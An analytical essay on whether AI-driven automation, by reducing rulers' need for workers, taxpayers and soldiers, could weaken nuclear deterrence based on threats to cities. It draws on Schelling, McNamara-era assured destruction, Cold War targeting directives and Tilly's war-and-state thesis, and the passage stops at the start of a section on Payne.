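# Nuclear threats against cities when rulers no longer need their populations

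## How threats against cities are meant to deter

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. In its best-known form, the threat is against cities, so a government that starts a major war can expect to lose its largest cities and a large share of its people. The threat has to deter whoever decides whether to go to war, often a single leader, and it works only if that leader counts citizens' deaths as a loss. Rulers have had practical reasons to do so, since they have relied on their people for taxes and soldiers. Artificial intelligence (AI) that could replace workers, taxpayers and soldiers would remove some of those reasons. Whether it would also weaken the threat depends on how the threat deters.

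### Punishment, denial and the choice of targets

Keith Payne (2023), in *The Rejection of Intentional Population Targeting for “Tripolar” Deterrence*, describes deterrence as a threat that a government declares but does not carry out, so that an opponent who remains physically free to act weighs the costs and benefits and decides not to. Payne, who has worked on nuclear planning in the Pentagon, firmly opposes targeting cities, but those who support it also accept this description of deterrence.

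Deterrence can work by denial or by punishment. Denial makes the act fail, or makes failure look likely enough that nobody tries. Punishment leaves the act possible but threatens harm afterwards. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the difference with criminals. Society can keep them out with walls and armed guards, or it can hurt them after the crime so that fear of the same treatment restrains others. Jail can serve either purpose, and success means holding many criminals if the aim is to confine them but few if the aim is to frighten people out of crime.

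Nuclear retaliation is mostly punishment. Schelling observed that a hundred million Soviet deaths would be useless for stopping a Soviet attack, especially if they came after it. Only the expectation of those deaths could be useful. He called this capacity "the power to hurt" and treated it as a form of bargaining power that depends on several conditions. The side making the threat has to know what its adversary treasures and what scares him. The adversary has to understand which behaviour will bring the violence and believe that he can avoid it by behaving otherwise, because someone who expects to die whatever he does has no reason to comply. The threat also needs a person to frighten. A driver who forces his way through an intersection relies on other drivers to value their cars and their limbs, and Schelling noted that this threat does not work against an unmanned vehicle.

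Strategists also sort nuclear threats by target. Counterforce threats are aimed at an opponent's military targets, including its nuclear forces. Countervalue threats are aimed at what the opponent values apart from its armed forces, which has traditionally meant its cities and people. Countervalue targeting is easier and cheaper, and needs less capable weapons, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ups and Downs of Counterforce* (2005) explains. Cities are few and easy to destroy, and their number hardly grows, whereas an opponent can dig more missile silos. The distinction between counterforce and countervalue overlaps with the one between denial and punishment, but doesn't match it exactly. A strike on silos can serve denial by destroying missiles before they are launched, but the threat of that strike can also work as punishment if the ruler values the missiles.

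### Cities as hostages

An army of Athenian exiles and Spartans besieged the tyrant Hippias on the Acropolis. He had plenty of food and drink, and Herodotus thought the besiegers would soon have gone home if they hadn't caught the defenders' children being sent out of the country. To get the children back, Hippias and his party agreed to leave Attica within five days. Schelling retold the story in a footnote and added that long-range weapons make it possible to threaten an enemy's children without capturing them first.

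Capturing the children left the walls and supplies intact, but it worked because they belonged to the people who could surrender the fortress. If the Spartans had caught the children of potters in the lower town instead, Hippias might well have stayed.

For most of history, an army had to win before it could inflict mass harm on a nation's civilians. In the First World War, German soldiers could not reach French civilians until they had broken through the Allied lines. Nuclear weapons changed this, since a missile can destroy a city while the army defending it is still intact. Nuclear-armed rivals could therefore hold each other's populations hostage even in peacetime.

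A government can hold an enemy's cities hostage only while they survive, because once it has destroyed them it can no longer threaten to do so. US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara drew on this idea in a June 1962 speech. He proposed that in a nuclear war the United States should aim at Soviet forces and spare Soviet cities, to give Moscow the strongest possible incentive to spare American ones. In a later passage of *Arms and Influence*, which Isegoria's *We are dealing with a process that is inherently frantic* (2026) reprints, Schelling described live cities as assets and as a means of influence over the enemy.

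The arrangement also depends on weapons that can survive an attack. As Schelling put it, two gunfighters in a Western town can each kill the other, but the slower one may die alone. If one side can destroy the other's missiles on the ground, its own cities are no longer under threat and striking first becomes attractive. Strategists therefore highly value the second strike, meaning nuclear retaliation by forces that have survived an opponent's first attack. McNamara said in his 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence* that the United States had 41 Polaris submarines with 656 missile launchers, most of them hidden at sea at any time.

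Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, compared a standoff between two retaliatory forces to an exchange of hostages. He argued that "inhumane" weapons, which can kill civilians but cannot hit the other side's missiles, may be more stabilizing because neither side would be tempted to shoot first.

### McNamara's standard

Planners still had to decide how much of an enemy's population to hold at risk. McNamara's standard was assured destruction, which *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* defined as a clear ability to destroy Soviet or Chinese society "even after a surprise attack". He distinguished this from damage limiting, the ability to reduce the harm an enemy could do to the United States and its allies.

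The required level of destruction changed over time. *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, by the budget director Kermit Gordon, summarized the late 1963 test as the destruction of 150 Soviet cities, 30 percent of the population (68 million dead), half of industrial capacity and the government's controls. A year later McNamara put it at about a quarter of the population and more than two-thirds of industry. The version that became standard, which his former aides Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith later recorded, was 20 to 25 percent of the population and 50 percent of industry.

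These numbers rested on judgment, not on a study of what Soviet leaders could bear. In his memorandum of December 1964, the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, McNamara conceded that the question of how much destruction was needed to deter "cannot be answered precisely". Enthoven and Smith, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, called the standard a "judgment" that the President, Congress and apparently the public had accepted. Analysts could, however, calculate how much damage each further warhead would add. By their estimate, a hundred one-megaton warheads would kill 15 percent of the Soviet population and destroy 59 percent of industry. Two hundred would raise this to 21 and 72 percent, and beyond that the returns diminished sharply, partly because the hundred largest Soviet cities held roughly 24 percent of the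 population and 64 percent of industrial capacity. The threshold thus sat close to the point where more missiles stopped adding much destruction, which made it a sensible limit on spending but weak evidence of what would deter the Politburo.

American planning against China shows the same habit more plainly. In 1964 planners considered what it would take to destroy China as a "viable" society. They found that killing 30 percent of its people, or 212 million, would take an exorbitant number of weapons because 84 percent of the population lived in the countryside. They reduced the requirement to what the weapons could reach, which was 30 cities, 30 percent of the urban population and half of industrial floor space. They did not consider whether Mao Zedong would have minded losing those cities.

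Assured destruction also set a fixed standard that gave McNamara grounds for refusing requests for more missiles. William Kaufmann, who had advised him, said in 1996 that it was primarily "a device to try to fend off the Air Force", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*.

Assured destruction was a declared standard for how large the nuclear forces should be, and the actual war plan was quite different. The Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP) contained five attack options in 1964, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (2018), which analyzes a declassified military review. Four covered only military targets, and the fifth, a retaliatory option, added cities and industry. Planners gave first priority to the enemy's nuclear forces and treated urban and industrial targets as a "secondary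 concern". In the plan adopted in 1962, only 18 percent of the weapons were assigned to cities and industry, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, which concludes that assured destruction "never went into actual effect".

That conclusion is slightly too strong, since the fifth option did aim to end the Soviet Union's existence as a viable society. But it was deliberately kept separate, because the Joint Staff reasoned that if every option included cities, any American strike might automatically lead to the destruction of American cities in return. Leaving out Soviet cities would have spared fewer civilians than it might seem. Pentagon estimates of the period put Soviet deaths at 70 million in a strike on military and urban targets, and at 55 million in a strike on military targets alone with ground-burst weapons. Later administrations also gave up city targeting as declared policy, partly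 because they doubted that it threatened what Soviet leaders valued most.

### Whose loss counts

McNamara's 1964 memorandum held that destruction on this scale would be "intolerable punishment to any industrialized nation". Nations do not decide on war, however; leaders do. The condition for deterrence by punishment is easier to see in symbols. A leader refrains from an act when

p × D > G

Here G is the gain the leader expects from acting, compared with leaving things as they are. The leader's estimate of the chance of retaliation is p, which depends on whether the other side's weapons would survive and whether its government would dare to use them. D is the loss that retaliation would bring, as the leader weighs it. The formula simplifies by assuming that the leader multiplies and compares these quantities, which people in a crisis may not do. But it matches the bargain Schelling described,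 in which the adversary must end up worse off for acting once he takes the threatened penalty into account.

Suppose that a leader values seizing a neighbour at 10, puts the chance of nuclear retaliation at one half, and weighs the loss of the country's main cities at 100. The expected loss is 50, which exceeds the gain, so the leader does not attack. A second leader of the same country faces the same missiles but weighs the loss of those cities at only 15. The expected loss is then 7.5, less than the gain, so this leader attacks, even though retaliation would kill just as many people. A more credible threat could deter the second leader, because certain retaliation would raise the expected loss to 15. But if a leader weighs the loss of the cities at less than the gain, even certain retaliation does not deter.

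D therefore belongs to the person who decides, not to the nation, and the value that person places on civilian lives is only one part of it. Schelling saw that a people's suffering can differ greatly from its leader's loss. German bombs in 1940 were pure violence to Londoners, but to Churchill they were a cause of inefficiency because they made people late for work or afraid to go. A few casualties were not going to change his decisions. Nuclear weapons cause vastly more suffering, but whether the threat of it deters a leader still depends on that leader's own values.

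The value of a population as a hostage may depend on how much use its ruler has for it. Schelling writes that from about 1648 until Napoleon, the monarchs of western Europe fought largely with mercenaries, in wars small enough not to need mass enthusiasm. The loyalty of a Bohemian farmer did not matter decisively to the King of Prussia or the Emperor of Austria, and hurting people was not a decisive instrument of war. After Napoleon mobilized a whole nation, ordinary people fought the wars, supplied the food and made the weapons. Where they could influence whether a war continued, hurting them served a purpose. Schelling was describing one region over three centuries, not proposing a law, and he gave other reasons for the earlier restraint: kings did not want to ruin the lands they were fighting over or to discredit monarchy. Even so, his account suggests that a population's value as a hostage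 can change with how a state fights and feeds itself.

### The argument in five premises

AI might change it again. The argument that it would runs as follows.

1. Punishment deters a leader only through what that leader values.
2. Leaders value their populations partly because they need them, as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and supporters.
3. AI could end much of that need, by doing the work that supports the economy, the administration and the armed forces.
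4. If the need ends, the leader gives less weight to civilian deaths.
5. Threats against cities then deter less, so deterrence needs other targets or fails.

Few dispute premise 1. Schelling, who saw merit in holding cities hostage, and Payne, who rejects it, both start from what the adversary values. The claim that leaders value people partly because they need them is also modest, though people disagree about how large a part need plays and which people a given ruler needs. The claim that AI could end this need is a forecast about politics as much as technology.

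Premise 4 is the most open to objection. A leader who no longer needs the population may still care about it for other reasons, and if those reasons make up most of D, losing the need changes little. Premise 5 can also be disputed, since threats against something other than cities might deter as well as threats against cities have. Even without such an alternative, a smaller D undoes deterrence only once p × D no longer exceeds G. The first leader in the example above would still be deterred if losing the cities mattered almost four-fifths less, with D falling from 100 to just over 20.

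## The reasons a leader has to protect a population

A leader can fear the destruction of the country's cities because it would kill taxpayers, potential soldiers, and perhaps the leader's own children. The loss D in the inequality p × D > G is the sum of these losses. AI could reduce some of them without affecting others, so it matters how much of D comes from the leader's need for the population.

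### Need, exposure and concern

Leaders of most modern states need their populations mainly for revenue and labour. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts labour's share of US GDP at around 60 percent, and the share has stayed near that level for over a century. A government that lost its workers would lose much of its tax base, along with the people who run its power stations and hospitals.

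The ruler doesn't lose everything that the economy loses, because governing people also costs money. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, the sociologist Charles Tilly (1985) illustrates this with a model by the economic historian Frederic Lane. A prince collects 75 million pounds in taxes, spends 50 million on the armed force that holds off foreign enemies and controls his subjects, and keeps 25 million. If a war then killed half of his taxpayers and the survivors paid what they paid before, revenue would fall to 37.5 million. If the armed force still cost 50 million, his surplus would become a shortfall of 12.5 million. But by the same arithmetic, he has no fiscal reason to protect subjects who cost the treasury more than they pay.

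A ruler may also need his subjects as soldiers. This need is separate from the need for revenue, because rulers have often used tax money to hire foreigners instead. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) reports that foreigners made up perhaps half of the Dutch Republic's forces in the 17th century, and more than four-fifths of the troops under Swedish command in several battles late in the Thirty Years War. Even when a ruler does need his subjects as soldiers, this gives them limited protection, since he wants conscripts alive in order to send them into battle.

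Political support comes from the people whose votes, obedience or loyalty keep the leader in office, and their number varies enormously between regimes. Fear of revolt is easily confused with the need for support, but it affects a nuclear threat differently, because a leader loses something when a supporter dies and may gain when a potential rebel does. A dictator who has kept bread cheap for thirty years because he fears the crowds in the capital would, in that respect alone, be safer without them. But after a nuclear strike he would have to fear the survivors, who might blame him for it, and the soldiers and police who had lost their families.

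Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that citizens have bargaining power because leaders cannot have an economy or a military without them, so they can remove leaders who do not meet their needs. This explains well why leaders look after living citizens. It also explains why a leader would regret the deaths of workers and soldiers, but not why he would regret the deaths of people he only feared.

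Rulers, their families and their ministries are mostly in large cities, so a missile aimed at the population may also kill the government. This gives rulers a reason to protect the population even if they don't need it. A leader's exposure depends on geography, warning time and the thickness of bunker walls.

Leaders may also care about the population for its own sake. A leader who cares about the people sees each death as a loss. One who cares about the nation may put its territory or independence first, and might accept millions of deaths to preserve them. One who cares about a legacy wants the approval of later generations, and so has a reason to want some people to survive.

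Automation would most directly weaken a leader's need for people's taxes and labour, and machines that can fight would weaken the need for soldiers. The need for political support depends only partly on the economy. A general strike frightens a government that needs the strikers' work, but elections can make people matter to a leader even if they produce nothing. Exposure does not depend on the economy, and neither does concern, at least in the short run. Over decades, leaders who no longer dealt with people as workers and taxpayers might come to think about them less, though this is conjecture. Need and concern are also hard to tell apart from outside, because a leader who wants to keep his taxpayers behaves much like one who cares about them.

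### How war raised the standing of ordinary people

Rulers have needed ordinary people more at some times than at others, so history offers a rough test of whether people gain when the need rises. Tilly thought that in western Europe they did, largely by resisting. Kings made war to hold off their rivals. They had to extract the men, food and money for war from their populations, which required tax offices, courts and police. Before the 16th century, an English king was supposed to cover his expenses from his own estates and tax his subjects only for war. The wars against Napoleon raised Britain's taxes from 15 to 24 percent of national income. Tilly argues that where ordinary people resisted such demands vigorously, the authorities conceded guarantees of rights, representative institutions and courts of appeal. Popular resistance achieved far more when part of the ruling class joined it,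 as many of the gentry did against Charles I.

The French Revolution is an unusually explicit case. *The Emergence of Citizenship in France and Elsewhere* (Tilly, 1995) recounts that in the autumn of 1792, with France at war, the revolutionaries gave the vote to wage-earners without property. They argued largely that men liable for military service should help elect the government for which they risked their lives. Servants, vagabonds and women still could not vote. Many of the men who were liable to serve disliked the terms. When the Republic demanded a great levy of troops in March 1793, a large part of western France rose against it. In Seysses, a village near Toulouse, an armed crowd reportedly shouted that people should exterminate the patriots because the government was exposing citizens to the risk of death.

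Tilly finds a similar sequence across Europe. As armies and navies grew after about 1750, rulers recruited their own subjects instead of mercenaries and raised new taxes to pay them. People resisted, officials repressed some and bargained with others, and the bargaining produced citizenship, a set of rights and duties that each side could enforce on the other. Citizenship didn't guarantee democracy or gentle treatment, since Mussolini and Hitler also stressed its bonds.

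In his 1985 essay, Tilly also considers rulers who escaped this bargain. Many states that became independent in the 20th century got their weapons and military expertise from a foreign patron, so their rulers never had to make concessions at home to get them, and their armed forces became powerful and largely unconstrained. This contrast supports the idea that people have less standing where rulers don't need them, but Tilly offered it as an argument and conceded that the essay contained "no evidence worthy of the name".

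Onorato and colleagues collected systematic evidence on the size of armies, but not on rights. They assembled figures for thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 and analysed 443 cases, each a year in which one of these powers was at war. The averages by century are as follows.

| Century | Average size of forces in war years | Average share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
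| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

They attribute the jump mainly to railways. Before trains, a large army had to live off the land and starved if it stayed too long in one place, which is one reason Napoleon's armies moved so fast. Trains could carry food to millions of men. After 1859, when France made the first significant military use of railways, the great powers fielded about two million more soldiers on average and mobilized two percentage points more of their populations. Each additional thousand kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers. Britain provides a check on this explanation, because railways help armies more than navies. Between 1813 and 1917, its navy grew by a little over 150 percent and its army by 1,231 percent.

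Onorato and colleagues argue that accurate long-range weapons then made mass armies less useful. After 1970, their date for effective cruise missiles, mobilization fell back to roughly its level before 1859. This finding is weaker than the one about railways. Great powers fought few wars after 1970, and the link with cruise missiles disappears when the researchers drop both world wars from the data. Nuclear weapons arrived in the same decades and may explain part of the decline. The researchers also caution that their source may inflate the size of China's forces.

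Larger armies may have raised people's standing. The mass wars of the 20th century coincided with a smaller share of income for top earners and more progressive taxes, and many scholars credit them with helping to create the welfare state, but the study relies on other research for these links. In its own data, democracies mobilized a larger share of their people, which could mean that fighting earns people rights or that people with rights are more willing to fight.

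The timing also fits the argument poorly. French labourers got the vote in 1792, but even in 1794 France had only 2.7 percent of its population under arms, compared with almost 2 percent under Louis XIV in the 1690s and over 15 percent in the world wars. The urgency of the need for soldiers may have mattered more than the number needed. The online essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* credits the modern rise of democracy partly to guns that favoured numbers over armoured knights, and its readers raise related objections. One points out that pikes and gunpowder had beaten cavalry by about 1500, long before democracy spread. Another argues that power goes to soldiers who are skilled and hard to replace, such as the heavy infantry of Athens, rather than to masses of interchangeable peasants.

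Great powers have since shrunk their armies, but people in Britain and France have kept their votes and pensions. That counts against any theory in which people's standing depends only on their service as soldiers. It counts less against the broader claim that their standing depends on rulers needing them, because these governments still depend on their citizens' taxes and still lose office when enough citizens vote against them.

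Schenoni, in *Bringing War Back In*, judges that research in several fields has largely validated Tilly's thesis that war made the state. Hendrik Spruyt, one of its critics, holds that the ability to wage war was itself a product of earlier economic change and the political coalitions that followed, as Hui explains in *How Tilly's State Formation Paradigm is Revolutionizing the Study of Chinese Statemaking*. If Spruyt is right, ordinary people may owe more of their standing to their work and taxes than to their military service, but rulers needed them either way. The history is fairly good evidence that being needed gives people bargaining power, but it doesn't show how much of a ruler's dread of losing them comes from need and how much from concern for them.

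### A baseline example

Suppose that a leader values the gain from an attack at 20 (G) and puts the chance of nuclear retaliation at 0.8 (p). The leader weighs the loss of the country's main cities at 15 for revenue and labour, 5 for soldiers, 5 for political support and 5 for concern. Then

D = 15 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 30

p × D = 0.8 × 30 = 24

The expected loss of 24 exceeds the gain of 20, so the threat deters the leader. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured such weights for a real ruler. Adding the losses together is also a simplification, because they overlap. For example, a ruler with no revenue cannot pay soldiers, and so loses less when they die. The sum also leaves out the loss of the regime, including the leader's own death, which many rulers would care about more than anything on the list.

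With these values, the threat works as long as D stays above 25. If a leader cared a tenth less about the cities, D would be 27 and the expected loss 21.6, and he would still hold back. If he cared a fifth less, D would be 24 and the expected loss 19.2, and he would attack, even though he would give up almost as much to keep the cities as he hopes to gain by attacking. Deterrence can therefore fail even when a ruler still cares about the population.

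The number of people under threat also matters. Suppose a country has 50 million people, and its ruler needs 20 million workers and cares about nothing else. If anyone can do any job, losing one million people barely affects him, because others can take their jobs. Losing 40 million would leave him with at most 10 million people for 20 million jobs. The million people he could most easily spare are worth very little to him, although the population as a whole is worth a great deal. So if a ruler lets a poor province starve, that does not show he would accept the loss of every large city.

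Assured destruction would have both killed engineers and wrecked many of their factories, so farm workers could not simply have moved into the empty jobs. A leader's concern for the population need not follow this pattern, because a leader who grieves for each death loses as much with the first million deaths as with the fortieth million.

### Three imagined rulers

The threat still deters a ruler who needs her people, even if she has a deep shelter, stocked for years, with room for her family and staff. The baseline sum already leaves out her own safety, so her D is still 30. If she felt nothing for the public, D would be 25 and the expected loss would exactly equal the gain, so she would still have no reason to prefer attacking. The shelter can't protect the country whose taxes pay for her rule, but losing that country matters to her only if she expects to come out and govern again. A sick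 ruler of 85 may not care much about ten years of lost taxes.

Suppose a ruler needs nobody because machines supply his income and guard his palace. He has no feeling for the public, but he lives in the middle of the capital. A strike on the cities could take from him only his own safety and whatever he keeps around him. The threat deters him if he values these at more than 25, which he may well do, since most people value their own lives highly. But the strike would endanger him only because of where he lives, so one warhead on the capital would frighten him as much as two hundred spread across the country. He also chooses the date of his attack, so he can arrange to be somewhere else. Moving his family and ministers would be harder to hide and might warn the enemy.

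A third ruler has the same machines and a remote shelter, but she wants people to remember her as the saviour of the nation. Concern is all that remains of D, and it would have to weigh more than 25, at least five times its weight in the baseline. That is possible for someone who has built her life around being remembered this way. But the same ambition may make war more attractive. If she expects historians to honour her for recovering a lost province, G might be 40 instead of 20, and D would then have to exceed 50. The scale of the destruction would also matter to her, because the loss of two cities on the way to victory could become part of her legend, while the loss of every city might leave no nation to remember her.

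## The Cold War dispute over what leaders value

During the Cold War, American officials had two objections to threatening Soviet cities, and documents from the 1970s and 1980s often don't separate them. The first, which concerns D, was that Soviet leaders valued other things more than their people, so losing their cities might not be the loss they feared most. The second, which concerns p rather than what rulers value, was that Soviet leaders would not believe the threat, because a president who destroyed Soviet cities could expect to lose American ones.

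### From cities to the instruments of rule

Richard Nixon inherited a targeting policy from the early 1960s that emphasized large attacks on Soviet nuclear forces and war-supporting industry. The smallest of its five attack options used 2,500 warheads, according to the State Department's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*. A Soviet leader might well have doubted that any president would order such an attack over West Berlin. In January 1974 Nixon asked for options whose limits the United States could convey "clearly and credibly" to the enemy, according to a memorandum quoted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022). Smaller options would raise p by making the threat more believable, so Nixon could have wanted them even if he thought that Leonid Brezhnev cared deeply about the people of Moscow.

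Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger turned the request into instructions for planners that April. In the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Policy Guidance for the Employment of Nuclear Weapons* (1974), he disclaimed any intent to target "civilian population per se" and excluded residential buildings from the list of objectives, but acknowledged that attacks might still cause substantial damage to homes and people. In the largest attacks, planners still had to hit the urban and industrial resources that the Soviet Union or China would need to recover after a war. They aimed for moderate damage to facilities making up about 70 percent of the war-supporting economy, according to the National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012). Several smaller options against Soviet forces excluded urban targets.

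Schlesinger also told planners to destroy as much of the enemy's political leadership as necessary to stop it from waging war or controlling its own country, though he wanted some options to spare the highest command so that somebody could negotiate. He kept Schelling's idea of hostages too. The United States was to hold back attacks on other targets that enemy leaders valued highly, and threaten those targets to make the leaders end the war. Once planners stopped assuming that cities were the obvious hostages, someone had to work out what Soviet leaders would most hate to lose.

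Harold Brown, who became Secretary of Defense under Jimmy Carter in 1977, raised that question directly in statements to Congress that Payne quotes. He said the United States had to judge which assets Soviet leaders valued so highly that a threat to those assets would leave no doubt that any nuclear attack would make the leaders worse off. His answer, which is a claim about D, gave most prominence to their nuclear and conventional forces, the hardened shelters that protected their control centres, and their own lives.

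By then the Pentagon no longer routinely calculated deaths as an aim of attack. In 1977 Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, asked how many Soviet citizens would die if the United States attacked the population directly instead of industry. Brown (1977), in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Brown*, replied with manual calculations and warned that the underlying databases did not allow a precise answer. A decade earlier, McNamara's analysts could estimate the deaths expected from each additional hundred warheads.

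Brown then commissioned a review of targeting, which the former State Department official Leon Sloss led and completed in 1978. The review concluded that the Soviets had a concept of victory even in nuclear war, and that they expected to fight, survive, and have enough forces left to dominate the post-war world. According to a Department of Defense memorandum on the study, American plans should therefore make a Soviet victory "as seen through Soviet eyes" as improbable as possible by threatening military forces, command and control, and military support. Payne writes that the review also doubted that threats to kill large numbers of people and destroy much of industry would deter, especially in anything less than full-scale war. The particular doubt about smaller wars suggests that credibility was again part of the problem.

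At a meeting in April 1979, Carter's advisers were divided over what "really" deterred the Soviet leadership, according to the National Security Archive's account of the declassified minutes. Brzezinski and Secretary of State Cyrus Vance thought it was the threat to the Soviet population, but Brown disagreed. They all understood that attacking industry would kill people living nearby, so the dispute was about which part of the destruction would frighten the Politburo.

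Brzezinski nevertheless became, with Brown, one of the main makers of Presidential Directive 59, which Carter signed on 25 July 1980. He wanted more limited options because he thought all-out war became more likely if it was the only nuclear war the United States could fight. His support is therefore poor evidence that he had come to think Soviet leaders were indifferent to their people. One of the directive's makers had said a year earlier that threatening populations deterred best, although the directive is often cited as the moment when Washington gave up that threat.

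In *Presidential Directive/NSC-59*, Carter (1980) wanted any adversary to see that no plausible outcome would be a victory "on any plausible definition of victory". If deterrence failed, the United States would first strike mainly at nuclear forces, command centres, armies, including those on the move, and the industry that supported them. Planners also prepared attacks on the system of political control and on industry in general, which a president could order at once or withhold for a long time. The United States thus still threatened the civilian economy, but no longer as its first threat.

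Newspapers revealed the directive within weeks, and Brown wrote to reassure NATO's defence ministers. In the message, quoted in NZPA's *U.S. tries to calm N-strategy worries*, he wrote that the Soviet leadership most valued political and military control, nuclear and conventional military power, and the industrial capacity to sustain military operations. He added that Soviet leaders should have no illusions about what nuclear war would mean for "Soviet State power".

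The evidence behind such lists was weak. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's leading expert on the Soviet Union, warned that officials might be giving Soviet military writing too much weight. He said a Soviet reader of American military writing could easily conclude that Americans had the same options and beliefs. Later studies cited by the National Security Archive supported him. They found that Soviet military leaders thought neither side could win a nuclear war, had "no working definition of victory" and had little confidence that their country would survive. Sloss's review therefore seems to have been wrong about Soviet hopes of winning, but it may still have been right about what Soviet leaders feared losing, since a leader can dread nuclear war chiefly because it would end his rule.

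Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's Secretary of Defense, gave the best-known version of the list in 1986. He wrote that the Soviet leadership most valued itself, its military power and political control, and its industrial ability to wage war. He had already told Congress that designing weapons to kill populations was neither necessary nor sufficient for deterrence. Neither Brown's list nor Weinberger's includes the general population, and industry appears only because it makes weapons.

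The Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review applied the same reasoning to North Korea. It described the Kim regime's survival as paramount to North Korea and warned that any North Korean nuclear attack would "result in the end of that regime". This threatens regime survival, meaning the ruler and ruling group staying in power, without specifying how the United States would remove them. The Biden administration's 2022 review restated what it called a long-standing policy of not purposely threatening civilian populations or objects. The Obama administration in 2013 and the Trump administration in 2020 had said much the same.

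American military lawyers have also considered a ruler's tax base. According to the Nautilus Institute's *US Strategic Command on Nuclear Weapons & Laws of Armed Conflict*, a US Strategic Command paper of April 2015 treats economic infrastructure as normally civilian if it matters only for the tax revenue it brings in, but leaves room to argue for attacking it. Revenue and labour made up half of D in the baseline example, so these lawyers' reading of the law would normally protect much of what a ruler who depends on taxes has to lose.

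### Smaller arsenals and vaguer wording

Britain had too few missiles to cover a long list of Soviet military targets, so its planners adopted what became known as the Moscow criterion, which required the British force to be able to destroy the Soviet capital on its own. Moscow held the Party leadership, the ministries, the military command and several million people, so Britain could threaten it without deciding which of these the Soviet leaders valued most. When the Soviet Union built missile defences around Moscow, Britain spent heavily on Chevaline, a programme to get its Polaris warheads past them. If Britain had cared only about the number of dead, it could have saved the money by aiming at Leningrad and Kiev, which had no such defences. British officials evidently thought that the seat of power had value as a target beyond the number of people who would die there. When Margaret Thatcher's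 government explained its decision to buy Trident missiles in 1980, it described the aim as posing a threat to key aspects of Soviet state power.

French strategists of the 1960s focused on the attacker's potential gain, G. They reasoned that a weak country could deter a strong one if it could do more damage than the strong one stood to gain by conquering it. France was a limited prize, so G was low and France did not need to threaten everything that Soviet leaders valued. Large cities were suitable targets for a small force of inaccurate weapons. French presidents later described the targets differently. In January 2006 Jacques Chirac spoke of striking a regional power's centres of power and its capacity to act, and in February 2020 Emmanuel Macron defined such centres as political, economic and military nerve centres. Most nerve centres of that kind are in cities, so an opponent can learn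 more from the new wording about what France wants to destroy than about how many people would die.

The nuclear doctrine that Vladimir Putin approved in November 2024 threatens an aggressor with unacceptable damage but doesn't name the targets. This spares Russia from having to guess publicly what American or European leaders value. Leaders who read it have to imagine the targets themselves, and they are likely to think of whatever they would least like to lose.

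### Past losses and talk of survival

Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, supported the doubts about D with a historical argument. In *Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War*, which the magazine *Commentary* printed in July 1977, he estimated that the country had lost perhaps 60 million people since 1914 to two world wars, a civil war, famine and purges. The United States had lost about 650,000 in all its wars since 1775. He argued that two countries with such different histories could not have the same idea of unacceptable damage. He also thought the military balance was shifting in Moscow's favor. That October he told a Harvard audience that the Soviets would surpass the Americans in almost all aspects of nuclear arms development by 1981 or 1982, as Gadecki reported in *U.S. Defense* (1977).

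The Harvard Crimson's *An Impossible Dream* argues that centuries of living with open frontiers had taught Russians that losing lives, territory and resources was not fatal, provided that the political authority and its army survived to counter-attack. Reason's *Soviet Realism* (1981) says that every Politburo member was a veteran of Stalin's rule, under which the regime had accepted killing 20 million of its own people as an administrative necessity.

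The deaths in the war of 1941 to 1945 are weaker evidence that Stalin was indifferent to his people than the deaths in his purges. Hitler forced the war on him, and surrender would have destroyed his state and killed many more people. A ruler who fights on may value his people highly and still have no better option. Stalin ordered the purges himself and could have stopped them. But they removed people he thought dangerous or could spare, and left him with the factories, the army and most of the taxpayers. As with the starving province in the last section, accepting some deaths does not show that a ruler would accept the loss of everything.

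McNamara's 1963 test required 68 million Soviet dead, close to the total Pipes counted since 1914. But Pipes's total built up over decades, during which the state kept or rebuilt its industry and won its largest war. McNamara's missiles would have killed that many people in a single war while destroying half of industry and the government's controls. Soviet history offered no precedent for surviving that, as the Crimson's own condition that authority and the army remain intact shows.

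Time's *Rethinking The Red Menace* replies that even a homicidal or genocidal enemy is not supposed to be suicidal. If the Soviet Union had destroyed every American land-based missile, its leaders would still have had to expect a pulverizing blow from submarines and bombers to their country, and perhaps to their command bunker. This is a good answer to anyone who thought the Soviet leaders could not be deterred. It does not settle whether Brown or Brzezinski was right about what those leaders valued, because the same blow threatened both the country and the bunker.

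Mao Zedong's remarks in November 1957 seemed to show even less regard for his people. He told a gathering of communist leaders in Moscow that a nuclear war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, or even half. He said the survivors would live in a socialist world and the population would recover in time.

Mao was trying to encourage his allies. Elsewhere in the speech he argued that material strength does not decide everything, citing the Second World War. The Western powers had 70 million tons of steel, yet they travelled to Yalta to ask for help from Stalin, who had started with 18 million tons and lost half of it. China had no nuclear weapons until 1964, and a government that cannot retaliate has good reason to act as if threats do not frighten it, because its enemies may stop making threats if they come to believe that D is small. A ruler who would be appalled to lose his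 cities has the same motive for making such a speech as one who would hardly notice, so the speech is weak evidence of which kind of ruler Mao was.

Calling Mao's remarks in Moscow a bluff goes too far. Within five years his policies caused a famine that killed tens of millions of Chinese, and he was slow to abandon those policies. That is stronger evidence that he cared little about his population than anything he said there. But he stayed in power through the famine, with his army and Party intact, and he had no reason to expect the same after an American nuclear attack.

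### Payne and the population as an instrument

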